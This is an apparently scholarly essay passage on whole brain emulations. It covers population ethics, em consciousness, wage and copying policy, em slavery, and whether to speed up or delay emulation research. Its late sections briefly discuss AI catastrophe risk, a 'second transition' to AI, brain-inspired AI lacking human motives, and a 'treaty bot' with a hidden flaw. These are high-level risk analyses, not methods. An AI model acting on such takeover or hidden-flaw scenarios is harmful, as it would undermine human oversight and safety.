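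Some philosophers therefore prefer a view on which an extra good life counts for a lot when few people exist and very little when many do. This view avoids some of the oddities in small populations, but in a population of trillions it works much like the average view.

Another approach is to deny that all good things belong on one scale. Mogensen describes a version of the total view that gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy, creativity or understanding, and one for simpler pleasures. We compare two populations by their total higher goods, and consider pleasures only if those totals are tied. A population whose lives contain higher goods is then better than a population of any size whose lives contain only muzak and potatoes.

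This view counts strongly against ems only if employers have removed nearly everything except contentment from their lives, which is roughly what Alexander feared. The contented lawyer still has skill, achievement and some friendship. If her life scores even 1 for higher goods and a human life scores 100, 101 lives like hers rank above one human life. The view also implies that the slightest gain in a higher good is worth more than any amount of simple pleasure, though Mogensen mentions an attempt to soften this implication.

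#### Do near-identical people add less?

*Eigenism* (2026) proposes a reply that seems well suited to a world of copies. On its view, a person's value depends partly on their connections to a community and on what they add to it that nobody else does. Newcomers who are barely happy and have little distinctive history overlap heavily with one another, so their total contribution approaches a limit as their number grows, whereas on the total view it would keep increasing.

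Most em jobs would go to copies of about a thousand people, so ems might add even less on this approach than a crowd of ordinary strangers. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. Their view seems more plausible, at least for suffering. If a firm tortures a million identical copies, few people would say it has done barely more harm than if it had tortured one. Anyone who discounts happy copies but not miserable ones needs to explain why.

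### Happy lives and miserable lives

Many people think it would be terrible to have a child who would suffer constantly and then die, but don't think a couple make the world worse by deciding not to have a child who would have been happy. According to the procreation asymmetry, adding a life below the neutral level makes the world worse, but adding one above it makes the world neither better nor worse.

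An obvious reason for accepting the asymmetry is that a miserable em can complain about having been created, but nobody exists to complain when a happy em is not created. Hanson seems to reject this reasoning. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, he said that universal abundance would require strict limits on population, which would mean abundance for people who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet exist. But if a limit on copying works, the people it excludes will never exist, so they cannot be poor.

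Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". They warn that a strict version of this principle would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, because those people do not exist yet. Most people who find the slogan appealing would therefore want a weaker principle, such as giving extra weight to people who already exist.

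If good lives count for nothing and bad ones count against the world, the em world might seem hard to defend. Suppose 1% of the ten trillion ems have lives worth −10 and the rest have lives worth 1. On the total view, they add 8.9 trillion. If we ignore the good lives, we count only a loss of 1 trillion. The same reasoning would count against letting humanity continue, since some future humans will certainly be miserable.

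Mogensen argues that this reasoning is mistaken because it assumes that a bad change and a neutral change must add up to a bad one. The philosopher John Broome showed why supporters of the asymmetry cannot assume this. His argument works with one human and one em.

- The human lives alone at 5. Adding an em at 1 is neutral, so the world with the human at 5 and the em at 1 is no worse than before.
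- If both were at 4 instead, total welfare would be higher and they would be equal, which seems better than 5 and 1.
- A world with both at 4 therefore cannot be worse than the human alone at 5, even though the human has lost 1 and the only other change was neutral.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out the badness of other things. Mogensen uses a similar argument to show that adding one bad life together with a much better one need not make the world worse. So someone who accepts the asymmetry does not have to reject an em world merely because some ems would be miserable.

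The greed also works in the other direction, which is a worse problem for the defenders. Suppose a human's welfare rises from 5 to 6 because of an em whose own welfare is 1. A world with both at 5 would be better. But a world with both at 5 is no better than the human alone at 5, because it only adds an em with a good life. So the world with the human at 6 and the em at 1 cannot be better than the human alone at 5. On this view, the world would be no better even if ems made every human richer and were glad to exist themselves.

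This would also block the first step of Huemer's argument, but it is a very odd result. That is a good reason to doubt that happy lives are neutral, though not a decisive one, since every other view has odd results too. Shulman and Bostrom mention a more moderate position, on which we have no duty to fill the future with happy people but must make sure that the good in it outweighs the bad. An em world with 1% of its population in misery would pass that test, provided the other 99% really were content.

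### If ems might not be conscious

This argument assumes that ems feel something. Bostrom and Shulman state that sufficiently accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious, because consciousness depends on the right structure and processes, not the material. Caplan has written that ems "wouldn't really be conscious anyway". According to Hanson, Caplan's main concern about an early draft of *The Age of Em* was that it focused too little on humans, since Caplan does not think robots can be conscious.

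As part of his case, Caplan argues in *Is It Really Conscious?* that behaviour is weak evidence of feeling. A diary can describe grief, and *War and Peace* expresses more complicated feelings than most people do, but nobody thinks either book feels sad. Nor does anyone think thermostats or video games have feelings, although they respond to us. He concludes that we need a much better reason to think a machine is conscious than that it acts conscious. If AIs feel nothing, he says, preferring a world with trillions of them and no humans "could well be the greatest normative error ever made".

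Caplan is right that behaviour is not enough, but the case for ems also depends on what produces the behaviour. A diary describes grief because a grieving person wrote in it, whereas an em would say it was grieving because a model of a human brain had gone through the same steps that lead a human to say so. One of his readers asked why it should matter if silicon chips replaced someone's brain cells, as long as the chips did everything the cells had done.

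That question is difficult for Caplan, though some philosophers would answer it. John Searle argued that running a program can't by itself produce a mind, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. An accurate em seems more likely than not to be conscious, but neither side has a test that could prove it.

One way to handle the doubt is to multiply the ems' welfare by the chance that they are conscious. If that chance is 10%, the ten trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each add an expected 1 trillion, which is still twice the welfare of all the humans. If no humans lose anything, the em world is better on the total view even if the chance is tiny. The same discount applies to miserable ems, so doubt about consciousness also reduces the expected harm of a bad em world.

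The discount matters much more if humans would die out. The world would then lose 500 billion for certain, and its expected gain would be 10 trillion multiplied by the chance that ems are conscious. The gain equals the loss if that chance is 5%. If the chance is 1%, the expected net loss is 400 billion. A defender who thinks ems are probably conscious and Caplan, who is nearly certain they are not, could therefore both accept the total view and still disagree about whether human extinction would be a minor loss.

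An expected value also does not show how the risk is spread. If there is a 10% chance that ems are conscious, there is a 10% chance that nearly all of them are and a 90% chance that none are, rather than a guarantee that a tenth of them will be happy. Someone who dislikes large gambles might refuse to stake humanity on those odds even if the expected value were positive.

Consciousness may not be the only thing that matters, however. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* mentions that some minds could have few conscious experiences but strong desires, and some philosophers think that satisfying or frustrating such desires could matter morally. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen questioned whether people should focus so heavily on subjective experience when deciding which beings count. If he is right to question this, ems are more likely to matter than to be conscious. But defenders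 of the em world would then have to show that ems' desires were satisfied, and could no longer appeal to how good their lives felt.

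## Whether fewer and richer emulations would be better

On the total view, ten trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each are far better than no ems. But five trillion with a welfare of 3 each would be better still, because total welfare would be 15 trillion instead of 10 trillion. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare can therefore welcome ems and still object to subsistence wages, if the hardware and energy used by the last few trillion copies would do more good shared among fewer ems.

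### How many ems should share the resources?

Suppose N identical ems equally share a fixed amount of resources, R. Each em consumes c = R/N, including her hardware and energy. Let c₀ be the consumption at which her life would be neutral, and let her welfare be the natural logarithm ln(c/c₀). Her welfare is zero at c₀ and negative below it. Each doubling of her consumption adds the same amount to her welfare, which roughly matches the results of surveys comparing happiness across countries.

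Total welfare is the number of ems multiplied by the welfare of each:

W = (R/c) × ln(c/c₀)

As c rises, W changes at the rate (R/c²) × (1 − ln(c/c₀)). This rate is positive until ln(c/c₀) reaches 1 and negative afterwards, so W is greatest when c is e times c₀, or about 2.7 times the neutral level.

An em added to a population of N has a welfare of ln(c/c₀). To support her, each of the others gives up about 1/N of their consumption, which lowers each one's welfare by about 1/N and their total welfare by about 1. Another em is therefore worth adding only if her own welfare would be above 1.

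In the table, c₀ is 1 and there are 1,000 units of resources to share.

| Consumption of each em | Ems | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.10 | 87 | 24% |
| 1.65 | 606 | 0.50 | 303 | 82% |
| 2.72 | 368 | 1.00 | 368 | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.30 | 230 | 63% |
| 43.5 | 23 | 3.77 | 87 | 24% |

A world of ems living at 1.1 times the neutral level is no better than a world with one-fortieth as many ems living at about 44 times the neutral level.

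A participant in an online discussion of Hanson's forecast made a similar point without the algebra, calling his vision "far, far worse" than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion because it need not preserve total welfare, let alone increase it. Parfit stipulated that the larger population has more total welfare. In Hanson's world, new ems compete with existing ones for resources, and copying may continue after the total starts to fall. The participant seems right about this, but "far, far worse" is too strong. As long as the ems' lives are worth living, their crowded world is still better, on the total view, than one with no ems.

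### If more ems produce more

Ems also work, so adding one increases what there is to share. Suppose output is proportional to N to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1. A newcomer then adds a fraction a of the average share to output, and the others give up only the remaining fraction, 1 − a. This lowers their total welfare by about 1 − a, so the best level of consumption is c₀ × e^(1 − a). That is closer to neutral than before, because newcomers produce part of what they consume.

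In the earlier illustrative economy, a is one half, so the best level is about 1.65 times neutral. Ems there receive only wages, but wages are always half of output, so the same rule applies. Running an em costs 2, and competition pushes the wage down to 2. Whether that is too low depends on the neutral level.

| Neutral level | Total at a wage of 2 (2,500 ems) | Best wage | Ems at best wage | Total at best wage |
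|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,277 | 2 | 2,500 | 1,277 |
| 1.5 | 719 | 2.47 | 1,635 | 818 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.30 | 920 | 460 |
| 2.5 | −558 | 4.12 | 589 | 294 |

If the neutral level is 1.2, subsistence pay is the best possible, because the formula's optimal wage is slightly below the cost of running an em. At 1.5, subsistence still achieves 88% of the maximum. At 2.5, life at subsistence is not worth living, so having 2,500 ems on that wage is worse than having none.

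Subsistence is the income that keeps an em running and working, and competition does not make it equal the neutral level, which depends on what her life is like. Employers might lower the neutral level by copying people who enjoy living on very little, but they might instead copy people who merely put up with it.

Higher pay would mostly give emulations more free time. At a wage of 3.30, the contract lawyer could cover her running costs by working under ten hours a day instead of sixteen.

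The table leaves out the owners of the land, buildings and machines. Raising the wage from 2 to 3.30 cuts their total income from 5,000 to about 3,030, which lowers each owner's welfare by 0.5 on the same formula. If the neutral level is 2, each of the 920 ems gains 0.5, so the higher wage increases total welfare only if there are fewer than 920 owners.

The exact multiples depend on the assumption that welfare is logarithmic in consumption. In the example with fixed resources, the best consumption level would be twice the neutral level if welfare were 1 − c₀/c, and four times the neutral level if it were √(c/c₀) − 1. The example also assumes that ems are identical, live equally long and care only about their own consumption. It supports a moderate increase in pay more strongly than it supports any particular wage. A critical-level view would favour a larger increase.

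### A minimum wage

Suppose the government in the illustrative economy sets a minimum wage of 4 before copying begins. Employers hire ems until one more would add less than 4 to output, which happens at 625. Nobody lends money to a copy who can't find work, so the economy has 625 ems earning 4 instead of 2,500 earning 2. The owners' income is 2,500 instead of 5,000. If the government waits until there are already 2,500 ems, 1,875 of them lose their jobs, and those without savings can no longer pay for their hardware.

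Employers could openly get round a carelessly written law. An investor could pay a copy 4 and take back 2 in loan repayments, leaving her at subsistence again. Ems willing to live on 2 would then win jobs by accepting the largest debts. An employer could also run an em at twice the usual speed. She would do two years' work in a year but cost about 4 to run, so a minimum of 4 per calendar year would still leave her at subsistence. The law would have to set a minimum for what an em keeps after debt repayments, for each hour she experiences.

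Hanson's objection, as he told io9, is that the further a minimum wage rises above the market wage, the more eagerly businesspeople will evade it by secretly copying themselves.

### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. A few people would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would respond by restricting reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or by issuing a fixed number of permits. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for these humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

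A limit of 625 permits would also raise the wage to 4, but the ems might not receive the extra money. If the government auctions annual permits to investors, bidding will push the price of a permit up to about 2, and the ems will still live on 2. They keep the gain only if each permit belongs to the em who uses it and she cannot sell it or borrow against it.

A bond is more flexible. Suppose the creator must guarantee each copy an income of 4 and may not recover the money from her. An investor seeking a profit will stop at 625 copies, but a rich em who wants company can create a copy who earns less than 4 and pay the difference.

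Bostrom and Shulman think regulation is necessary because digital minds can reproduce quickly and cheaply. It would protect safety nets and the minds that firms create for profit, but they also see a threat to voting. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either control their creation or give up one person, one vote. They add that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run.

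A limit hurts anyone who wanted more copies of themselves for company, as well as the owners. If it is too tight, it also prevents good lives that the total view counts as a gain. With a neutral level of 1.2, limiting the illustrative economy to 625 ems would reduce total welfare from 1,277 to about 752. A government that cannot measure the neutral level could easily set the limit too low.

One of Hanson's readers expected ordinary ems to enforce limits themselves, perhaps with a death penalty for making unauthorised copies, because unrestricted copying would be the greatest threat to their way of life. The first 625 ems would have a motive to enforce the limit, since they would earn twice as much under it, but each would also have a motive to break it by copying herself.

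### Taxing copies and paying ems

In a mailing-list exchange, Hal Finney questioned Hanson's claim that ems who copy themselves heavily must prefer the result. Each em's decision to copy herself pushes down everyone else's wages, so ems could all end up with an outcome none of them wanted. Hanson replied in *Re: Upload Economics* (2000) that this is a "pecuniary externality", an effect on other people that works only through prices. A better product also hurts its maker's competitors, but in a competitive market their losses are matched by other people's gains.

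In the illustrative economy, for example, adding one em to a population of 2,500 lowers the others' total wages by about 1 and raises the owners' income by about 1. These income changes roughly cancel, but their effects on welfare may not. If welfare is logarithmic in income, an owner a hundred times as rich as an em gains only a hundredth as much welfare from an extra unit of income as the em loses by giving it up.

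Hanson also told Finney that some redistribution would leave every creature better off than if ems were not allowed. This may be true, but it is hard to design a redistribution that makes ems richer. If the government taxes each em 2, copying stops at 625 ems, where the wage is 4 and each em keeps 2 after tax. The tax reduces the number of ems without making them richer. If the government then divides the revenue equally among all ems, a new copy pays 2 and gets 2 back, so copying resumes until there are 2,500 ems, each living on 2 again.

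Any payment that new copies can claim leads to the same result, because investors keep making copies until an em's wage, minus taxes and plus payments, barely covers her running costs. The government could instead pay only the first hundred ems. The revenue of 1,250 would give each of them 12.5 on top of the 2 they keep, while the other 525 would still live on 2.

Owners lose from the tax because there is less labour to work with their equipment. Anyone who runs an unregistered copy avoids the tax. Hanson preferred taxes to a ban because he expected total wealth to still grow faster than it would without ems, though more slowly than it would with untaxed ems. But he warned that especially heavy taxes on ems might be unwise because they could provoke a revolt, and that political systems often fail to identify and compensate the people who lose from a change.

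### One share for each family of copies

A participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggested treating all the copies of one original as a single "citizen unit". Each unit would have a fixed number of votes and a basic income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy, whether it contained one em or a billion. It could make as many copies as it could afford and would govern itself.

This avoids the problem with paying every copy, because a family that makes another member has to divide the same income among more people. Wages could still fall to subsistence, but an em in a small family would have other income to live on. Members of large families would lose the most compared with equal payments.

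Another participant pointed out that most ems might belong to those families. Suppose 99 families have ten members each, one has 10,000, and every family receives 100. Members of the small families get 10 each and members of the large one get 0.01, but the large family contains 91% of all ems. The system can guarantee comfort only to ems whose families limit their size, and they may be a small minority.

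The proposal could also trap people. The proposer thought that being oppressed by your own copy was almost an admission that you would have done the same. This is a poor defence, because the victim has not oppressed anyone and might not have done so even with the power to. The proposer also suggested something like child protective services to remove abused members, and allowed that copies who had changed enough might leave. But if every departing copy could claim a full share, families would split to collect more money. To prevent this, the proposer suggested an annual quota of new units, tied to economic growth. Ems who applied too late would wait in their old family, or run very slowly or not at all until a place opened.

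Votes raise the same difficulty. The opening post of *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among ems, asked what "one person, one vote" could mean if a person can be copied repeatedly. One reply argued that giving each copy a vote would lead either to severe limits on legal copies or to a huge majority of copies without votes. Another suggested delaying a copy's vote until it had diverged from its original. Shulman and Bostrom mention making the creator share her own voting power with her copies. This seems reasonable for a day-old copy, but much less fair to one that has lived separately for ten years and has its own marriage and opinions.

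### Hidden copies and rival countries

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* warns that minimum wages and copying limits could increase slavery. If an em costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to copy ems against their will and torture them into working on secret computers. The post says finding these computers might require continual inspection of every object that could contain one. It recommends letting wages fall close to subsistence, so that slavery would bring little profit.

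The danger is probably smaller for a modest increase in pay. With a wage of 3.30 and a running cost of 2, a hidden slave earns her owner 1.30 a year, or 65% of her running cost, compared with 900% in Hanson's example. But even relatively few slaves could do great harm. If the neutral level is 2, the 920 legal ems have a total welfare of 460, and 92 hidden ems with a welfare of −5 each would cancel it.

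Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector that would work much like Ruth's auditing copy, reporting any crime and then forgetting what it had seen. People could check its source code. They concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. They want such monitoring whatever wage emulations earn, because people could imprison or abuse digital minds inside a computer. If inspections took place for that reason, counting copies might add little to their cost.

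Inspectors would still have to decide what to do with an illegal copy. Deleting her would punish the victim, but letting her stay would weaken the limit. Bostrom and Shulman mention restricting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. This would remove one reason to make them, but it would also treat them worse than other ems for something they did not do.

Competition between countries may be harder to deal with. Much em work could cross borders as data, so an employer could run ems wherever the rules were weakest. Hanson told io9 that minimum wages would disadvantage the places that adopted them, and that the few places friendliest to ems would soon dominate the world. If two economies started at the same size and one doubled every month while the other doubled every two months, the first would be 64 times as large after a year. At the slower growth rates Caplan expects, such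 a gap would take much longer to develop.

The disadvantage could be large even with moderate rules. Cutting the number of ems from 2,500 to 920 in the illustrative economy lowers output by 39%, leaving less to invest or spend on defence. Countries would therefore have a strong reason to adopt limits together. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly build a "treaty bot", an artificial mind committed to enforcing their agreement, but warn that one side might hide a flaw in it that the other could not detect.

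## Whether to speed up or delay brain emulation

Judging the em world to be good or bad does not settle whether research on brain emulation should go faster or stop. Funding and laws might change when ems arrive, how likely they are to arrive at all, or the terms on which they live and work, and some of these changes matter much more than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an em world is worth 10 if it protects its workers and −10 if it doesn't. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that ems ever arrive and, if they do, a 60% chance that they are protected. The expected value of their arrival is then 2, so raising the chance of arrival by one percentage point adds 0.02. Raising the chance of protection by one point adds 0.1, five times as much. Someone who put the chance of protection at 40% would rather ems never arrived, but would value an extra point of protection just as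 much, so people who disagree about whether ems should arrive can still want the same laws to protect them.

### Hanson's case for speed

In 1994, Hanson gave researchers reasons to hurry that depend on computers getting cheaper. If political opposition delayed work on emulation, the computer industry would still advance. Supporting technologies would then be more mature when the first em ran, so ems could take over more jobs in less time. Hanson thought such a sudden change would be more likely to cause military and social upheaval.

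The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one em at human speed on current chips would cost about $40,000 an hour, while a senior professional costs about $200. If the price of computing halved every two years, an em built today would take about 15 years to become as cheap as the professional, and people would have time to adjust. If opposition delayed the first em by 20 years, that em would cost about $39 an hour and could undercut the professional immediately.

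Hanson's other reason is that faster computers would give the first people copied a larger lead over those copied later. On slow computers, someone scanned a year after the first volunteer would be a year behind her in experience. If computers were cheap enough to run her at a thousand times human speed, the gap would be a thousand years. Employers would also already know her work. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen ems might then fill almost every kind of job. He also suspected that ems might lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, which would limit the lead.

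He expected delay to make ems arrive more suddenly, because the hardware they run on would improve in the meantime. But he expected nanotechnology to arrive more gradually if it came later, because ordinary factories would have improved by then.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that developing emulation earlier looks safer because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. They add, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more ems would then exist at the start. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners can stop others from stealing processing time, but could destabilise world politics if they can't. They tentatively recommend open research and open software, but warn that openness may be more dangerous if computers are impossible to secure.

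These arguments support faster work on scanning and brain models, but not faster progress in chips, which would make ems' arrival more sudden. They are also weaker if ems are so far off that computing will be cheap by then anyway.

### How much anyone can change

Hanson later said, in the online discussion of Armstrong's post about unhappy ems, that people tend to overestimate their personal influence on such large and distant matters. He thought they might bring ems a bit sooner or make the transition a bit more stable, but could not choose between ems, AI designed from scratch, and neither. When someone asked why, if so, his analysis was worth having, he answered that even a small influence is worth using carefully.

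He had already argued in 1994 that a ban would only postpone ems unless it covered the whole world, because some country would develop them eventually. Even a world government might miss some secret copying.

The field is so small, though, that a few people could probably change its pace. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and think that any one of them can profoundly affect its course. Their short summary for funders, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, says that anyone entering the field can have "outsized impact". This is compatible with Hanson's view, since a project that is easy to speed up may still be impossible to prevent forever.

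The effect could also disappear later. The 2026 memo predicts that AI able to do most human work will arrive before ems and then finish the research itself, making most earlier work obsolete. On that assumption, it estimates that spending $100 million now would bring ems forward by about nine days. The estimate is very rough, and its author used the AI model Claude to help with the calculations. The memo does not consider whether ems would have moral status, so its doubts about the value of such spending do not address the argument from the number of worthwhile lives.

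### Protecting the first ems

The best reason for delay is that laws on ems' status, copying and pay would work better if they were in place before ems existed. Slavery would be most profitable while ems were scarce, and a late limit on copying would leave existing ems without work. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, the philosopher and neuroscientist Anders Sandberg warned that without foresight an em might not legally be a person, so nothing would stop others from editing its mind destructively.

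Delay helps only if legislators use the time to pass protections for emulations. It could also backfire if a country that paused to write good laws lost the lead to a country that had none. But the first human scan would be hard to hide. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. A government could therefore let research continue but refuse to permit a human scan until the protections were in force.

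Early ems could also suffer because of flaws in the technology. Researchers would probably emulate animals first, and in *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is just as cruel. Virtual animals might eventually replace laboratory animals, but Gizmodo's report notes that making accurate ones will probably require experiments on real animals.

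A flawed human scan could produce someone with brain damage, and Sandberg thinks the people responsible would have a duty to care for that person. He told an audience that "we don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses", according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

According to the 2026 memo, most existing brain models keep the connections between cells fixed. A human em built that way might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories. If its connections changed by slightly wrong rules, its emotions and personality might diverge from the original person's, as they do in someone who has taken a drug for a long time. The memo warns that the result could be someone who was "effectively drunk or insane". Since scanning destroys the brain, a team that had recorded the wrong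 molecules couldn't scan it again.

An emulated volunteer might wake up confused and beg the team to stop. The team might then switch her off, adjust the model and restart her with no memory of the last attempt. Someone who only adds up welfare might accept a thousand such attempts if they led to trillions of good lives, but someone who thinks she has a right to refuse would not. She agreed to be scanned, but she may not have agreed to be restarted like this, and a confused emulation may be unable to give or withdraw consent properly.

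The problem would be worse for people who couldn't discuss the risks. Hanson thought many of the first ems might be cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of later revival) if researchers could more easily get legal permission to dissect and experiment with their brains. He suggested that such patients might want to give explicit permission in advance.

Waiting for better scanners and more animal tests would probably reduce the number of failed emulations, but waiting for cheaper computers could increase it, because an impatient team could then run thousands of faulty versions at once. Requiring animal emulations to learn and behave normally for months before anyone ran a human one, and making the team set aside money to care for anyone it damaged, would help more than waiting.

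### An earlier start or a better chance

Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) is about how much delays in colonising space should matter to a total utilitarian. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so delay wastes energy that could have supported lives. Bostrom estimated that each century of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. This assumes that most people would live as minds running on computers, as ems do. If everyone were biological, the loss would be about 10¹⁴ lives a second.

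Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than speed, even though haste seems to follow from these numbers. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last a billion years, starting it a year late would lose a billionth of it, while a catastrophe that prevented it would lose all of it. Reducing the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own figure was "over 10 million years".

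On the same assumption, a total utilitarian should accept a 50-year delay to ems if it raised the chance of a good long future by more than one in 20 million. But if humanity has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, and a society of ems would be safe from this, a 50-year delay would add almost five percentage points of risk, which would matter far more than the lost time. A total utilitarian should therefore prefer whichever date is safer, and that may be the earlier one.

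The start date of the em era matters more to someone who counts only the ems. If Hanson's em era would have lasted two years, and AI would end it on the same day whenever it began, starting six months late would shorten it by a quarter. For a total utilitarian who also counts the billion years afterwards, that loss is tiny, and ems' effect on the rest of the future would matter much more than how many of them live during the em era.

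People alive now have a different reason to want brain emulation sooner. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless something changes, so someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to take risks with technologies that might save them. In 1994, Hanson wrote that a person could become "effectively immortal" by uploading and resisting copying. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay might deprive some 600 million people of that chance.

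That figure is far too high if emulation stays expensive. At $40,000 an hour, a year of life as an em would cost about $350 million, so almost nobody could afford it. Developing emulation earlier would save very few people unless computing became cheap soon afterwards. It would save nobody if, as some philosophers believe, a person whose brain has been destroyed does not survive as an em.

### Where the technology stands

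Brain emulation has made progress but remains far from copying a person. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* in the 1980s and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see every signal each cell sends. Researchers have known the wiring of *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, for nearly 40 years, yet nobody has faithfully emulated the whole animal.

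Computers are no longer the main obstacle to better brain models. In 2024, a team used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran about 120 times slower than a real brain. Such models mainly lack data about how real neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues don't know whether an emulation needs details such as hormones or the cells that support neurons.

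By one estimate, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, could arrive within a decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. Mammals are much harder to emulate. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse's brain and another $7–21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing of its neurons. If work on smaller brains succeeds, he optimistically guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily take another 20 to 50 years.

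This weakens Hanson's argument for speed. If the cost of running an em started at $40,000 an hour in 2026 and halved every two years, it would fall to about $20 an hour by 2048. The transition could then be sudden even if nobody had tried to delay it. To make it gradual, researchers would have to finish decades ahead of Schons's guess.

AI is much closer than brain emulation to doing human work. Hanson expected ems to come first because, after nine years of AI research, he had the impression that human-level AI would be very hard to design, though he acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed. The 2026 memo estimates that a current AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an em would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, compared with perhaps a few tens of millions on brain emulation. The memo predicts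 AI with general human abilities within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

An AI can also imitate a particular person without being an em. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons describes emulation as replicating the architecture that produced the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy her style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. A client who only wanted a contract drafted might not care about the difference. The argument that an em would be conscious doesn't apply to such an imitation, because the model doesn't go through the steps her brain went through.

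If AI does most work more cheaply than ems, employers will have little reason to copy anyone. An em's wage would fall below its running cost, so ems would exist only if people paid to run them for company, for their own survival, or because they believed that more good lives are better. Few ems would work for subsistence wages. A total utilitarian might still want trillions of ems, but would first have to consider whether other digital minds could be happier on the same hardware.

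### Whether ems would make AI safer

Some people who worry about AI want ems to arrive first. Ems would start with human motives, and people know a good deal about how humans behave. A company in a race might also release a badly designed AI before making it safe, because the AI can still be useful. Companies may be less tempted to do this with ems, since a badly copied brain would probably do little useful work.

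Those motives might not last, because ems who altered themselves recklessly and copied themselves freely could come to outnumber the cautious ones. A failed em society could also be worse than human extinction caused by AI, because it might contain trillions of miserable people.

Having ems first wouldn't avoid the dangers of AI, because ems would probably go on to build it. Bostrom calls this the problem of a second transition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it comes first. If ems come first, they bring a 10% risk of their own, and the risk from AI comes later. Ems should come first if their help cuts that later risk to 15%, which makes the total 23.5%, but not if they cut it only to 25%, which makes the total 32.5%. The break-even point is a later risk of about 22%.

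Research on emulation might also fail to produce ems but still bring AI sooner. Long before anyone could copy a whole person, researchers might understand enough about learning in the brain to build an AI that worked in a similar way but lacked human motives. Bostrom thought this brain-inspired AI would probably be less safe than either ems or AI designed from scratch. One participant in a workshop of AI-safety researchers reported that everyone there wished ems could come first but saw no way to get them without getting this kind of AI earlier.

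Filling gaps in the data with machine learning could add to the danger. If researchers didn't know how a brain cell changed over several hours, they could train a program to supply the missing behaviour until the whole model worked well. The result might seem human for half a minute and then gradually become something else. Mapping a brain's wiring without working out how it learns would probably be less risky.

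The 2026 memo argues that this fear is exaggerated at current levels of spending. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make AI arrive only about a day sooner, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI. But that average is a poor guide to the effect of a project close to success, which might reveal far more about how brains learn than all earlier work.

The memo also argues that ems would probably not be more trustworthy than AI, since engineers can inspect and test AI systems more thoroughly than they can a human mind. According to the memo, ems might help if governments agreed to halt AI development long enough for ems to arrive, but it estimates a 1% chance both that ems would be useful and that the world would agree to such a halt.

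Bostrom thought the case for speeding up emulation held only for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, not too worried about brain-inspired AI or a second transition, and convinced that ems and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. On the estimates above, AI would arrive well before ems, so extra money for emulation is unlikely to put ems first unless something also holds AI back for many years.

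### What each moral view would advise

A total utilitarian who expects ems to be happy still has no strong reason to hurry if a later start would be safer. A critical-level theorist would object to trillions of short lives on low pay, but might accept a brief em era if it made a long future of excellent lives much more likely. A person-affecting theorist would give the most weight to people who might die before emulation is available and those who might lose their income. A rights-based objector would reject experiments on ems who had not agreed to them, even if the experiments greatly benefited others.

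| View | Advice | Facts that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Choose the safer date, and work on ems' terms before their number | Whether typical ems would have lives worth living; whether having ems first would reduce the risk of catastrophe |
| Critical-level theorist | Delay or prevent mass copying at subsistence pay; allow fewer ems with long, rich lives | How good a life must be to improve the world; whether a temporary copy counts as a separate person; how ems would affect later generations |
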